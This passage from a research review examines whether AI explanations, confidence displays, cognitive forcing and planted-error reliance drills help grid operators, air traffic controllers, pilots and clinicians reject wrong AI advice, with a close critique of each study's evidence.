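These operators consulted the evidence behind the recommendations, which security analysts in the Sandia pilot seldom did. This is perhaps partly because GridOptions shows line loadings and switching actions, which operators need when choosing a plan, whereas the Sandia chart described a classifier. But the three operators were also working on set tasks while researchers recorded them. Researchers could use logs from ordinary evenings to check whether operators still open the tables when they are not being observed.

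The evaluation can't show whether the tool helps operators avoid a bad plan. Viebahn and colleagues say the test included no situations in which the AI offered a less ideal solution, and they suggest testing such situations in future work. They also didn't test a version of the tool without the plan comparison, so the scores don't show what the comparison adds.

### Scoring a decision that has no single right answer

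Decisions are particularly hard to score in grid studies because several actions may solve the same problem. Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022), of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the United States, offer one solution in *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*. They developed their method with an early-stage neural network that recommends what to do if losing one piece of equipment would push the grid outside its limits.

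Their main score, the system penalty, adds up how far each part of the simulated grid is outside its limits. Another score counts the cost of the operator's actions, such as starting a generator or changing its output. They also record how long the operator takes and how much the time between heartbeats varies. This variation tends to fall as mental workload rises. After each trial, the operator fills in a questionnaire about trust.

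The system penalty is valuable because it measures what happened to the grid, whether or not the operator followed the advice. If an operator accepts a poor recommendation and a line stays overloaded, the penalty reflects the overload even when the operator reports high trust in the questionnaire. Wenskovitch and colleagues tried the method on a single pilot participant. A pilot of that size can help developers improve the tool, but it can't show how operators in general respond to it.

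Dix and colleagues interviewed five operators at the Boxberg coal-fired power station, who were much keener on explanations than the air traffic controllers were. The two groups need different information. Operators can learn from an anomaly score only that something is wrong, so a display of the sensors that contributed to it shows them where to start looking. A suggested turn is already a specific action, which a controller can judge from the radar screen.

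### Water

Of the three kinds of control room, water has the least evidence on how people use explanations. A Norwegian wastewater case comes from a position paper, not a test with operators. Water companies therefore have to rely on evidence from other control rooms.

The findings about time pressure probably apply least to water control rooms, because tanks and reservoirs usually change over hours, while two aircraft can close a gap in minutes. But people with more time won't necessarily read explanations. The Spanish flow managers, for example, wanted to see the effects of a plan and had little interest in how the algorithm worked. The equivalent in a treatment works might be two forecasts of the quality of the discharged water, one if the operator follows the advice and one if the operator does nothing.

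### Which studies tested wrong advice

Only TAPAS reports a test in which the system went wrong. In some runs, the software issued instructions by itself while the controller monitored it, and the prototype malfunctioned. Controllers noticed every time and solved the remaining conflicts themselves.

Valle and colleagues say they expected this from well-trained controllers. They don't say how many controllers or runs there were, what the malfunction looked like or whether anyone had warned the controllers. A perfect record over ten runs, for example, would still be compatible with controllers missing about one malfunction in four. They also report no comparison with controllers who lacked the display, so the result doesn't show that the display helped. The main worry about over-reliance is that people will follow a sensible-looking instruction with a hidden flaw, which may be harder to catch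 than an obvious malfunction.

MAHALO recorded what controllers did with the advice as well as what they thought of it, but Westin and colleagues do not report giving them deliberately wrong advice. The ARTIMATION papers rely on ratings, interviews and brain signals. The GridOptions evaluation tested whether operators could use the tool and otherwise asked for their opinions. Fennedy and colleagues relied on interviews, as did the Boxberg team. The PNNL study is too small to show an effect in either direction.

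None of these studies therefore shows whether explanations help operators reject wrong advice. Experienced controllers' dislike of elaborate displays is a good reason to keep those displays off a radar screen, but it isn't evidence that they make controllers less safe. A repeat of MAHALO could fairly easily test whether explanations help controllers reject wrong advice, since its researchers already know how to collect each controller's unaided solutions. They could add a few instructions that would leave two aircraft less than 5 miles apart, and compare how many the controllers catch with and without the text that states the distance.

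## Whether explanations help clinicians catch wrong advice

Hospitals provide a critical service, and researchers there have run a kind of experiment that has not been done in control rooms. They knowingly give doctors and nurses wrong advice and test whether an explanation helps them reject it. These clinicians are trained for the task, unlike most participants in laboratory experiments on explanations.

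### A model with a visible flaw

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a biased model. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that regulatory guidance had suggested explanations could do this, but that nobody had established it.

The participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read short case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs suddenly stop working well enough. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Physician's Weekly (2023) reports that two cases came without AI, to set a baseline. The study randomly assigned clinicians to see the AI's predictions with or without explanations. According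 to MDedge, 226 saw explanations and 231 did not.

Some predictions came from a standard model and others from a systematically biased one. According to the summary by Patient Safety Learning (2023), clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points over a baseline without AI when they saw the standard model's predictions with explanations. This gain combines the effects of the predictions and the explanations. Accuracy fell by 11.3 points when clinicians saw the biased model's predictions, and explanations did not reduce this drop.

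These explanations highlighted what had influenced the model, which made the bias visible. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of low bone density in patients over 80, which was irrelevant to the diagnosis. An engineer who saw this would have known that the model had learned a bad shortcut. A clinician had to notice that the highlighted area was bone, realise that bone was irrelevant, conclude that the prediction was worthless and diagnose the patient unaided. The results don't show at which step clinicians failed. They may have ignored the explanation, or looked at it and trusted the prediction anyway.

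### Where doctors look when advice is unsafe

*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* describes an experiment that tracked the eye movements of 19 intensive-care physicians in a hospital's simulation suite. The physicians made a prescribing decision, saw a safe or unsafe AI recommendation with an explanation, and then decided again. The researchers tested four types of explanation.

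The physicians paid significantly more attention to unsafe recommendations than to safe ones, so they seem to have reacted to something odd. But they did not look appreciably more at any of the four types of explanation when the advice was unsafe. The researchers concluded that explanations did not appear to "rescue" the physicians. There was also no correlation between how useful the physicians said the explanations were and how much they looked at them, which is another reason to be careful with opinion surveys.

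Where people look is only a rough guide to what they are thinking, and a sample of 19 is small. Still, a physician who doubts a dose is probably more interested in the patient's blood pressure than in how the model works. Similarly, the security analysts in the Sandia pilot cared more about the file than about the classifier.

In another prescribing study, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, adding an explanation did not significantly increase how closely doctors followed the AI's suggestion. Several participants complained that the factors listed in the explanation did not seem physiologically plausible. The paper also cites an experiment with a tool for choosing psychiatric drugs, in which explanations did not protect clinicians from deliberately poor recommendations.

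### Reasons written by GPT-4

A written argument may be easier to check than a highlighted image, because it names the findings that support the diagnosis. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this with 101 US radiologists, who averaged 13.6 years of medical experience. Each radiologist saw a brief description and one or two scans for each of 20 real cases, and typed a diagnosis instead of choosing from a list.

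The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to four groups of 23 to 30 people. One group worked without AI. The other three received advice from GPT-4 in one of these formats:

- a single diagnosis with little or no explanation
- five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, each with a short justification
- step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis

The researchers did not correct GPT-4's errors. The table gives a range when the rate at which radiologists followed the advice differed between correct and incorrect explanations.

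| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% for the first choice | 2.5 points (not significant) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Written reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points (p = 0.001) | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists did best with written reasoning, and its 7.2-point lead over the bare diagnosis was statistically significant (p = 0.040). But they followed wrong advice about as often with written reasoning as with a bare diagnosis, so the experiment gives no sign that the reasoning itself helped them catch mistakes. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors, but the results support this only in comparison with the list.

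Written reasoning's lead over the bare diagnosis must therefore have come mostly from elsewhere. Radiologists with written reasoning followed right advice somewhat more often. They also received more of it, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its score from 15 cases out of 20 to 16. Written reasoning still had an advantage in a regression that allowed for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct (p = 0.016), but the advantage was not significant when the researchers kept only the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format. In those cases radiologists scored 89.6 per cent with the bare diagnosis, 95.8 with the list and 94.0 with the reasoning. Scores that high suggest GPT-4 was right in nearly all of these cases, so they provide little evidence about wrong advice.

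The list was the most harmful. When its first entry was wrong, most radiologists gave that entry as their diagnosis, even though the right answer was further down in three cases. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of named options makes people less likely to think of others. They cite earlier research on fault trees, which are diagrams of the ways a system can fail, where people overlooked causes that the diagram left out. This is a concern for any tool that gives operators a shortlist, including one of switching plans.

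The figures for wrong advice are less precise than the number of assessments suggests. GPT-4 was wrong in five cases with the bare diagnosis, seven with the list and four with the reasoning, so one unusual case could shift the result. The radiologists also answered only once, after seeing the advice, so nobody can calculate RAIR or RSR from the results.

GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists, so anything that made them follow it more often was likely to raise their accuracy. The GPT-4 version was from February 2024 and was already old when the radiologists took part in late 2025.

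### Adding an explanation to the same advice

To isolate the effect of an explanation, researchers have to compare the same model's advice with and without one. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) did so in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, in which 116 clinicians judged whether images showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. They worked first without AI, then with its diagnosis, and finally with both the diagnosis and an explanation. The explanation was more specific than a heat map because it named features that dermatologists already use, such as white lines or black dots at the edge, and outlined where the model had found them.

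In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) tested an improved version on 76 dermatologists, who judged 16 images with plain advice and then the same 16 with explanations.

Researchers have run similar comparisons in other specialties. A review by Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, cites an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours from 25 MRI scans, with a heat map as the explanation. *The Clinical Value of Explainable Deep Learning for Diagnosing Fungal Keratitis* reports results for ophthalmologists looking for a fungal infection of the cornea. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists checked 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions, some with plain advice and others with explanations.

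| Task | Accuracy alone (%) | With AI advice (%) | With advice and explanation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma, 2024 | 66.2 | 72.3 | 73.2 |
| Melanoma, 2025 | – | 79.9 | 82.7 |
| Brain tumours | 82.5 | 87.7 | 88.5 |
| Fungal keratitis | 89.4 | 93.3 | 94.2 |
| Lung lesions | – | 79.1 | 83.8 |

In the three experiments that measured all three conditions, advice added 4 to 6 points and the explanation added less than 1 point more. The 2024 melanoma team found no significant gain from the explanation (p = 0.34). In the other two experiments, the gains were larger, at 2.8 points (p = 0.013) and 4.7 points (p = 0.010).

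### Why the results differ

Chanda and colleagues offer several reasons why the 2025 melanoma experiment had a better result than the 2024 one. The 2025 model was more accurate, at 86.5 per cent compared with 81 per cent. Its display showed only the explanation in which the model was most confident, whereas the 2024 display showed all of them, including doubtful ones. Participants in 2025 only had to make a diagnosis, while those in 2024 also had to rate their confidence and trust for every image.

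These reasons are plausible, but chance alone could easily have produced the 1.9-point gap between the two gains. The published p-values imply a standard error of about one point for each gain and about 1.5 points for the gap. The 2025 gain is also small in practice. One image out of 16 is 6.25 points, so a gain of 2.8 points is less than half an image per dermatologist. With explanations, 34 dermatologists scored better, 20 scored worse and 22 scored the same.

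In both years, the order of the tests probably made explanations look more helpful than they were. Dermatologists always saw the explanation after they had judged the same image with plain advice, and a second look may help by itself. Chanda and colleagues reply that, in radiology studies, physicians were poor at recognising medical images they had seen before. But dermatologists could still do better the second time because they had practised the task. A third group that judged the images twice with plain advice would have separated the effect of the explanations from the effects of practice and a second look.

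The lung-lesion experiment avoids this problem because it compared separate groups, which makes it the best evidence here that an explanation can improve accuracy. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on diseased and healthy cases. Both groups detected disease at the same rate, 90.4 per cent, so the whole improvement must have come from fewer false alarms on healthy X-rays. The figures imply that radiologists judged about 77 per cent of healthy X-rays correctly with explanations, compared with about 68 per cent without.

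Studies differ on how clinicians' experience affects what they gain from explanations. In the 2024 study, clinicians with more experience of examining skin lesions through a magnifying instrument gained slightly more from explanations, but the 2025 experiment found no such link with years in dermatology. In the keratitis experiment, the AI's advice raised novices' accuracy by 8.3 percentage points and the explanation added another 1.7, while experts, who were 96.6 per cent accurate without the AI, gained almost nothing from either.

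Only the 2024 melanoma experiment reports how often clinicians agreed with wrong advice. They agreed in 63.0 per cent of cases when the advice came without an explanation and 67.9 per cent when it came with one. The difference was not significant, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of 1.2 percentage points to a rise of 10.9. Explanations are therefore unlikely to have made these clinicians noticeably better at rejecting wrong advice, and may well have made them worse.

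Meanwhile, the clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses rose by 12 per cent and their trust in the AI's decisions by 18 per cent. A hospital that judged the tool by its users' confidence would have considered it a clear success. The display with explanations also showed how certain the model was, but clinicians trusted the model equally whether that certainty was high or low.

### Faulty explanations for insulin doses

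Researchers can also keep the advice the same and make the explanation worse. He, Ying and colleagues (2026) did this in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*. Their software recommends an insulin dose for a hospital patient and lists the factors that most influenced it, using a variant of the Shapley value that also scores pairs of factors.

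Eight clinicians set doses for 40 cases, first alone, then with the AI's recommended dose, and finally with an explanation as well. On average, their doses differed from those of an expert panel by 1.14 units alone, 1.01 with the AI's dose and 0.89 with the explanation added. The improvement from adding the explanation was not statistically significant.

In ten more tests, the team replaced the explanations with faulty ones without telling the clinicians. They shuffled the factors and their scores at random, and experts checked that none of the results could be mistaken for a rare but genuine medical pattern. The benefit of the AI's help shrank and in some cases reversed, especially for the four junior clinicians.

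This is weak evidence, from eight people and ten cases, but it suggests that these clinicians read the explanations and reacted to them. It is less clear whether they reacted badly, because the benefit score combines the accuracy of the dose with the clinician's confidence in it, and losing confidence is a sensible response to a nonsensical explanation. The test also paired nonsensical explanations with good doses, which may lead a doctor to reject good advice. A sensible-looking explanation for a bad dose is more dangerous because it may lead a doctor to harm a patient.

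The project's own method could produce that second mismatch. To make explanations agree with medical knowledge, he and his colleagues added a penalty to the calculation whenever the scores broke a medical rule. In one case, a patient's lunchtime insulin had been halved the day before, from 6 units to 3, and blood glucose after lunch had risen. A doctor would take this as a reason to increase the dose. The original explanation showed the model using it as a reason to reduce the dose, but the penalty reversed the sign of the score, so the new explanation showed it as a reason to increase the dose.

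The team counts this as a correction, but the penalty changed only the explanation, not the model. If the model really had lowered the dose for that reason, the correction hid a dangerous fault that the original explanation had revealed. Experts rated 74.3 per cent of the final version's items as fully correct, up from 52.5 per cent, but their ratings measure how plausible the items are, not whether they reflect how the model works. A safer response to an absurd explanation is to check whether the model itself is at fault.

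### The quality of the clinical evidence

The review by Ud Din and colleagues shows that the better experiments are rare. They searched five databases for studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations in medical imaging, and found 5,687 records after removing duplicates. They rejected 90 of the articles they read in full because no health professional had evaluated the explanations, which was the most common reason for rejection at that stage. Of the 51 studies they kept, they rated only eight as having a low risk of bias.

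That rating depends partly on sample size. A study with fewer than ten clinicians is rated high-risk however well designed it is, and one with 10 to 19 can't be rated better than moderate. Ud Din and colleagues admit that these limits are somewhat arbitrary, but small samples are a weakness when clinicians differ as much as the dermatologists did. By the same rule, the insulin experiment would be high-risk and the intensive-care simulation moderate at best.

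The review's results also differed by type of explanation. In several studies, clinicians' opinions and performance both improved with explanations based on similar cases or named medical concepts. Feature attribution, including heat maps, more often improved opinions, but its effect on decisions was less clear. This fits the biased-model experiment, in which image-based explanations did not protect clinicians from wrong advice. The pattern is tentative, though, because the studies differed in many other ways and Haag's meta-analysis found no advantage for similar cases over feature attribution.

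*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, a review from September 2026, calls for studies that compare a prediction alone, a prediction with an explanation, and a prediction with both an explanation and a statement of uncertainty. It also recommends recording when clinicians override the AI and when they show automation bias. Few experiments on clinicians report enough wrong advice to measure either well.

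### From hospitals to control rooms

Professional experience does not reliably protect people from following wrong advice, and explanations have not been shown to provide the missing protection. Experiments on diagnosis, prescribing and skin cancer used different tools and kinds of explanation, but none found that protection. There is no obvious reason why grid operators or air traffic controllers would be immune.

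The biased-model experiment is especially relevant to forecasting because a model that predicts electricity demand may also learn a bad shortcut, which an attribution chart may reveal. But an operator would find such a flaw harder to spot than the clinicians did, because temperature, time of day and recent demand all belong in a demand forecast, whereas bone density has nothing to do with pneumonia. A chart could therefore look reasonable even when the model was using one of those inputs wrongly. Engineers who check hundreds of forecasts for the same odd pattern are more likely to find the flaw than an operator who sees one chart at a time.

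The percentages are much less likely to apply to infrastructure operators. In the GPT-4 experiment, the AI's main diagnosis was wrong in 20 to 35 per cent of cases, and half of the images in the 2025 melanoma experiment showed cancer. Operators would see far fewer AI errors and far fewer dangerous cases. Clinicians working through vignettes also have no patient to examine and usually no colleague to ask, so they lack some of the safeguards of an ordinary shift.

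The biggest difference between medicine and critical infrastructure is how people can check the advice. A radiologist may have to wait for a biopsy to check a diagnosis, whereas a grid operator who doubts a switching plan can often run another power-flow calculation before acting. If that calculation is quick and covers the likely problem, operators may catch more wrong advice than the medical results suggest, with or without an explanation. Someone who adjusts chemical doses at a water-treatment works is more like the doctor prescribing insulin, because both must choose a dose before they can see its effect.

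## Ways of presenting advice that are meant to reduce over-reliance

Explanations have not reliably helped people catch wrong advice, so some researchers have tried changing the advice itself, for example by showing it later or not naming a single best answer. The experiment closest to control-room work tested airline pilots.

### Pilots choosing where to divert

When a flight can't reach its destination, the pilots have to choose another airport. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, gave 32 professional pilots a tablet tool for this choice in a flight simulator. The tool had a map and a table of nearby airports, with the weather, runways, flying time and remaining fuel for each. Eight pilots used each of four versions:

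- **No AI:** The table appeared only once something had gone wrong, and the software did not assess the airports.
- **Recommendation:** In an emergency, the software ranked the airports and recommended up to three. Yellow and red cells marked the criteria that an airport barely met or failed.
- **Continuous hints:** The table was available throughout the flight, with coloured cells warning of problems such as a wet runway. The software never recommended an airport.
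- **Combined:** Pilots saw the hints during normal flight and the recommendations in an emergency.

The "AI" was a scoring formula that the researchers had tuned by hand, but it had so many criteria that pilots would have struggled to work out why it scored one airport higher than another.

In the scenario that tested over-reliance, pilots learned about an hour before landing that a power cut had closed Hamburg airport. The software recommended Hanover, the usual alternative, but it did not account for traffic, and other flights to Hamburg would also divert there. In the real event behind the scenario, Hanover had filled up. Zhang and colleagues counted pilots as over-reliant if they chose Hanover without considering the other diverted flights.

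| Version | Chose Hanover | Gave traffic as a reason to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Recommendation | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Continuous hints | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Combined | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

Pilots with a recommendation were six times as likely to over-rely as pilots without AI, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.92 to 39.18, so the true effect could be very large or zero. The paper's significance test appears more decisive (p = 0.02), but it was one-sided, testing only whether AI increases over-reliance. It was also one of three such comparisons, and correcting for that would raise the p-value to about 0.06.

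Eight pilots per version are too few to show whether the alternatives are better than a recommendation, which is what a designer mainly wants to know. When each is compared with the recommendation, a standard two-sided test on the published counts gives p = 0.61 for continuous hints and p = 0.31 for the combined version. If one pilot in each group had chosen differently, the hints and the recommendation would have tied at five out of eight. Also, only one of each pilot's three decisions was informative, because nearly everyone chose the same airport in the other two emergencies, whichever version they had.

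The no-AI result was also partly luck. Two of the seven pilots who avoided Hanover without AI did so because Berlin was closer, and did not mention traffic. The combined version did as well as no AI if only the pilots who raised the traffic problem are counted.

Even without a recommendation, the software still influenced pilots. It marked Berlin's slightly wet runways in red. Pilots without AI had dismissed the wet runways as unimportant. Many of those who saw the red cells also considered the runways safe, but found the red cells hard to ignore. A hint can therefore lead people to a bad choice by making a good one look worse.

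The hints took up less of the pilots' time than Zhang and colleagues had expected. After an engine failure, pilots with the hints decided 99 seconds sooner on average than pilots without AI (p = 0.025). When a passenger had a heart attack over the sea, pilots with the combined version were 82 seconds faster than those with only a recommendation, though the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.073). Many pilots with the combined version had already picked an airport in case of an urgent problem, and the recommendation confirmed their plan. Pilots with only the recommendation had to check it first. Planning ahead helped less when Hamburg closed, because pilots had prepared for a quick landing but now had time to choose.

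Seventeen pilots found recommendations helpful or wanted them, while 11 rejected them or found them unhelpful. Seventeen asked what the figures covered, such as whether the fuel on arrival included the final reserve, but only three asked why the software had recommended a particular airport. For 30 of the 32, the main benefit was having all the information in one place, which even the version without AI provided. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) warn in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that evaluations based on trust and reliance can miss this kind of benefit. Their position paper is about hospitals, but the point applies here because counting bad diversions doesn't measure the time pilots save gathering information.

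### Evidence for and against several options

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Miller proposes "evaluative AI", which gives evidence for and against each option, usually without recommending one. The user decides which options to examine. For example, a doctor who suspects melanoma could ask what in the image supports that diagnosis and what counts against it, then ask the same about the possibility that it is a harmless mole.

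Miller argues that experts tend to narrow the options by intuition and then look for evidence about each one left, and that a recommendation can fix their attention on one option too early. Ordinary explanations make this worse because they justify the recommendation. Miller limits the proposal to fairly important, infrequent decisions where people have time to explore. TenneT has deployed part of this idea in GridOptions, which lets operators compare several switching plans, but Viebahn, Niforatos and Koster still describe the tool as one-way assistance in *Designing for human-AI teaming in power system control room decision support*.

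Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested evaluative AI with 302 online participants, who judged whether 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. The software calculated the weight of evidence that each fact x provides for an option h:

weight = log [ P(x | h) ÷ P(x | not h) ]

If 60 per cent of high-priced houses are well built, compared with 20 per cent of other houses, good construction is three times as common among high-priced houses, so its weight for "high" is positive. A fact equally common in both groups has a weight of zero, and one rarer among high-priced houses has a negative weight.

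| What participants saw | Agreed with the model when it was wrong | Disagreed with the model when it was right |
|---|---|---|
| The recommended price and the evidence on it | 73.9% | 17.8% |
| The same evidence, with the recommendation hidden | 54.2% | 41.3% |
| Evidence on all three prices, with no recommendation | 53.3% | 24.4% |

People who saw evidence on all three prices made more accurate estimates than the others and took no longer. But the evidence misled everyone about one expensive house, because all of it favoured a medium price.

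The model was wrong on half of the houses, which favours any design that makes people rely on it less. Compared with giving a recommendation, showing evidence on every option reduced people's agreement with wrong answers by about 21 percentage points and increased their disagreement with right ones by about 7. If the same rates applied to 200 decisions in which the model was wrong once, the design would prevent about 0.2 bad decisions and lead people to reject good advice about 13 more times. The design would be worthwhile only if following bad advice did at least 64 times as much harm as rejecting good advice. That may be true of a switching plan that could black out a town, but not of most routine choices. This is only a rough guide, because the real rates would probably differ when errors are rare.

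A second experiment was less favourable. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, Kornowicz (2024) asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the probability that each of four individuals earned more than the median income. One group could click to see the evidence for and against, as Miller proposed. Other groups saw a recommendation, the evidence, both or neither.

Kornowicz scored accuracy by averaging the squared gap between each estimate and the truth. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25. The group that could open the evidence scored 0.230, the worst of the five, and the group with only a recommendation scored 0.173, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant (p = 0.154). People who could open the evidence took about 10 seconds longer per estimate than those with only a recommendation, and only 63 per cent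 opened it every time.

The experiments may disagree partly because Kornowicz's participants had to click to ask for evidence, while Le and colleagues' participants didn't have to ask for it in the same way. That fits the cost-benefit account of checking, in which people skip a step unless it seems worth the effort. Kornowicz's model was also not much better than the participants, so they had little to learn from it. Kornowicz did not measure over-reliance, so the experiment casts doubt on the gain in accuracy but not directly on the reduction in over-reliance. Neither experiment tested the design on experts, for whom Miller intended it.

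Experts may like advice that they can compare with their own judgement. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2025) reports an 18-month study of a Norwegian team building software to predict cerebral palsy from videos of infants. Standard explanation methods did not satisfy the hospital's clinicians, but a simple graph of the prediction did, because they could compare it with their own assessment. The study involved three clinicians and nine infants. The clinicians saw each prediction only after deciding on treatment, so the study is evidence of what clinicians will accept but not of whether they catch mistakes.

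### Deciding before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing means designing a tool so that people have to think before they accept its advice. The tool may ask for the user's own decision first, delay the advice by 30 seconds or show it only on request. The best-known test is a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos. According to Miller, the measures in that experiment slightly reduced over-reliance but did not significantly improve performance, and participants liked them least.

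Another form of cognitive forcing shows the explanation but hides the recommendation, so people have to draw their own conclusion. In an experiment by Gajos and Mamykina, this led to better decisions and more learning. Le and colleagues later tried it on house prices and also found a trade-off. It reduced agreement with wrong answers by 20 percentage points but increased disagreement with right ones by 23. Participants often ignored the evidence, probably because they couldn't tell which price it referred to.

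Professionals may be even more reluctant to change a decision they have already made. Le and colleagues cite experiments in which radiologists who judged an X-ray first made less use of the AI's advice, even though the AI was more accurate. This is a serious drawback of asking people to decide first, because an experienced operator may stick to a first choice despite good advice.

Zhang and colleagues also object that the user gets no help while making the first decision, which is often when help is most useful. But some pilots in their study suggested showing recommendations only after the pilot has made a decision. One compared this to a captain who avoids stating a preference so that the first officer will give an independent view.

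The time needed to make a separate decision matters more in some tasks than in others. In an emergency, it delays the response. In TenneT's evening grid check, though, operators could use the wait for the software's results to note which plan they would choose and which risks worry them, then compare their notes with the advice.

### Showing how sure the system is

*Show me the evidence* (2026) distinguishes remedies that get people to weigh the evidence themselves from those that help them judge how reliable the AI is. A confidence figure is of the second kind. If the screen shows 95 per cent for one recommendation and 60 per cent for another, the operator knows which to check more carefully. Zhang and colleagues cite several experiments in which showing the model's confidence made people's reliance more appropriate.

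*Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) compared six designs for AI help with diabetes-related meal planning, with 18 participants for each. Participants answered 20 questions alone, then with the AI's answer, and finally with an added feature. In 94 of the 203 cases where participants were right at first and the AI was wrong, they switched to the AI's answer before seeing the added feature. Accuracy improved significantly among people who saw the AI's confidence alongside their own (p = 0.004), but not among those the AI asked reflective questions (p = 0.302).

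These results don't establish that confidence figures work better than questions, because a change can be significant in one group and not in another by chance. Chen and colleagues also did not compare over-reliance between designs. Their summary says that charts of past performance, among other features, significantly improved accuracy, but their detailed results give p = 0.092 for that gain.

A confidence figure is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that advice labelled 95 per cent is right about 95 per cent of the time. Infrastructure companies will find calibration hard to verify at the high confidence levels they need. If 100 recommendations labelled 99 per cent all proved right, the true error rate could still be about 3 per cent.

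A confidence figure that is well calibrated on ordinary days doesn't help when an important fact is missing from the model's inputs. A confidence figure for Hanover would probably have been high, because the formula didn't include traffic. People may also ignore the figure, as the clinicians in the 2024 melanoma experiment seem to have done.

An alternative is to withhold advice that is less likely to be right. In an experiment by Ma and colleagues, cited by Kornowicz, people always saw the explanation but received a recommendation only when the AI was more likely to be correct on that case, and over-reliance fell. The drawback is that people get no recommendation on cases that are hard for the model, which may be the ones where they most want help.

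### Explanations in conversation

A chat window lets users ask for the explanation they need instead of reading one the designer chose. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 306 people, who decided whether loan applicants were creditworthy. Participants made a first decision, then saw the AI's advice and could explore it.

Some people used a dashboard with several kinds of explanation, including SHAP scores and counterfactuals. Others could get the same explanations by choosing questions in a chat, such as how a given feature affects creditworthiness. In a third version, people could type their own questions, and a large language model turned the explanations into fluent answers.

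People with the chat understood the system somewhat better than people with the dashboard and trusted it more. Both groups clearly over-relied on the AI, and the language model increased that over-reliance. He and colleagues suspect the cause is an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people think they understand something better than they do. A user who asks three questions and gets three clear answers may feel that they have checked the advice, even though the answers came from the same system as the advice.

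The participants were members of the public judging loans, and experts might ask harder questions. A chat could also have answered the pilots' most common question, which was what the figures included. A sensible compromise would be to let the chat retrieve facts that an operator can verify, such as an outage record or a limit on a line, but not argue for the recommendation. The loan experiment did not test this restriction.

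### Training on known failures

The other main approach is to teach people about the tool. In an experiment by Chiang and Yin, cited by He and colleagues, a tutorial on an AI system's limitations reduced over-reliance. A tutorial takes much less working time than a forced delay, because staff do it before their shift.

The experiment with pilots suggests that such training has to be specific. The table left out traffic, and the researchers had told every pilot that the software considered only what was in the table. Six of the eight pilots who received a recommendation still chose Hanover without thinking about traffic. In a better lesson, pilots might read about an airport closure that filled the nearest alternative airport, then look for what the software had left out. An equivalent for grid operators could be a plan that keeps every line below its limit but leaves the voltage unacceptable.

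Training can cover only failures that someone has already found, and a software update can make it out of date. Staff who have learned to expect one kind of error may pay less attention to others. If the training focuses too much on failures, they may also reject good advice.

### Testing staff with planted errors

A company that trains its staff still doesn't know whether they would notice a bad recommendation on a busy shift. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose testing this by secretly planting mistakes in an AI's advice. Staff who report the mistake pass, and those who act on it get feedback and perhaps training. The drills resemble the fake scam emails that many companies send their employees.

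Hunter and colleagues describe a drill for doctors who use AI to draft emails to patients. About one draft in a thousand would contain a small but important medical error, and the software would stop the doctor from sending that draft. Investigators would then check that the drill had caused no harm and explain its purpose.

The paper proposes the drill but reports no results from one. It outlines a trial with at least 150 medical students, who would answer 50 to 100 multiple-choice questions in an hour. One group would have no AI, another would have ordinary AI advice, and a third would have AI advice with one or two planted errors, followed by feedback. The trial would measure whether the feedback made students less likely to follow the AI's other mistakes, and whether it made them too suspicious of good advice.

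The risks depend on where the drill takes place. Hunter and colleagues rule out live drills in nuclear command and control, where staff should face planted errors only in a separate training environment. The same should apply to switching plans on a live grid. Hunter and colleagues also warn that drills could make staff anxious, lead them to reject good advice, or push them towards AI tools that the company doesn't monitor.

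Drills are also a poor way to judge individuals. Someone who accepts a planted error may have been unable to solve the problem, with or without AI. Hunter and colleagues define over-reliance as following advice on a problem the person would have solved better alone. A single drill can't establish that, and one pass or fail is weak evidence of how someone usually behaves.

The results are more useful for a whole control room, although still rough. If 10 of 40 operators miss a planted error, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14 to 40 per cent. A company could learn more from the same simulator sessions by randomly assigning operators either to see the recommendation at once or to write down their own plan first. It could then compare how many planted errors each group catches, how much good advice each rejects and how long each takes.

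## How explanations pass between roles in an organisation

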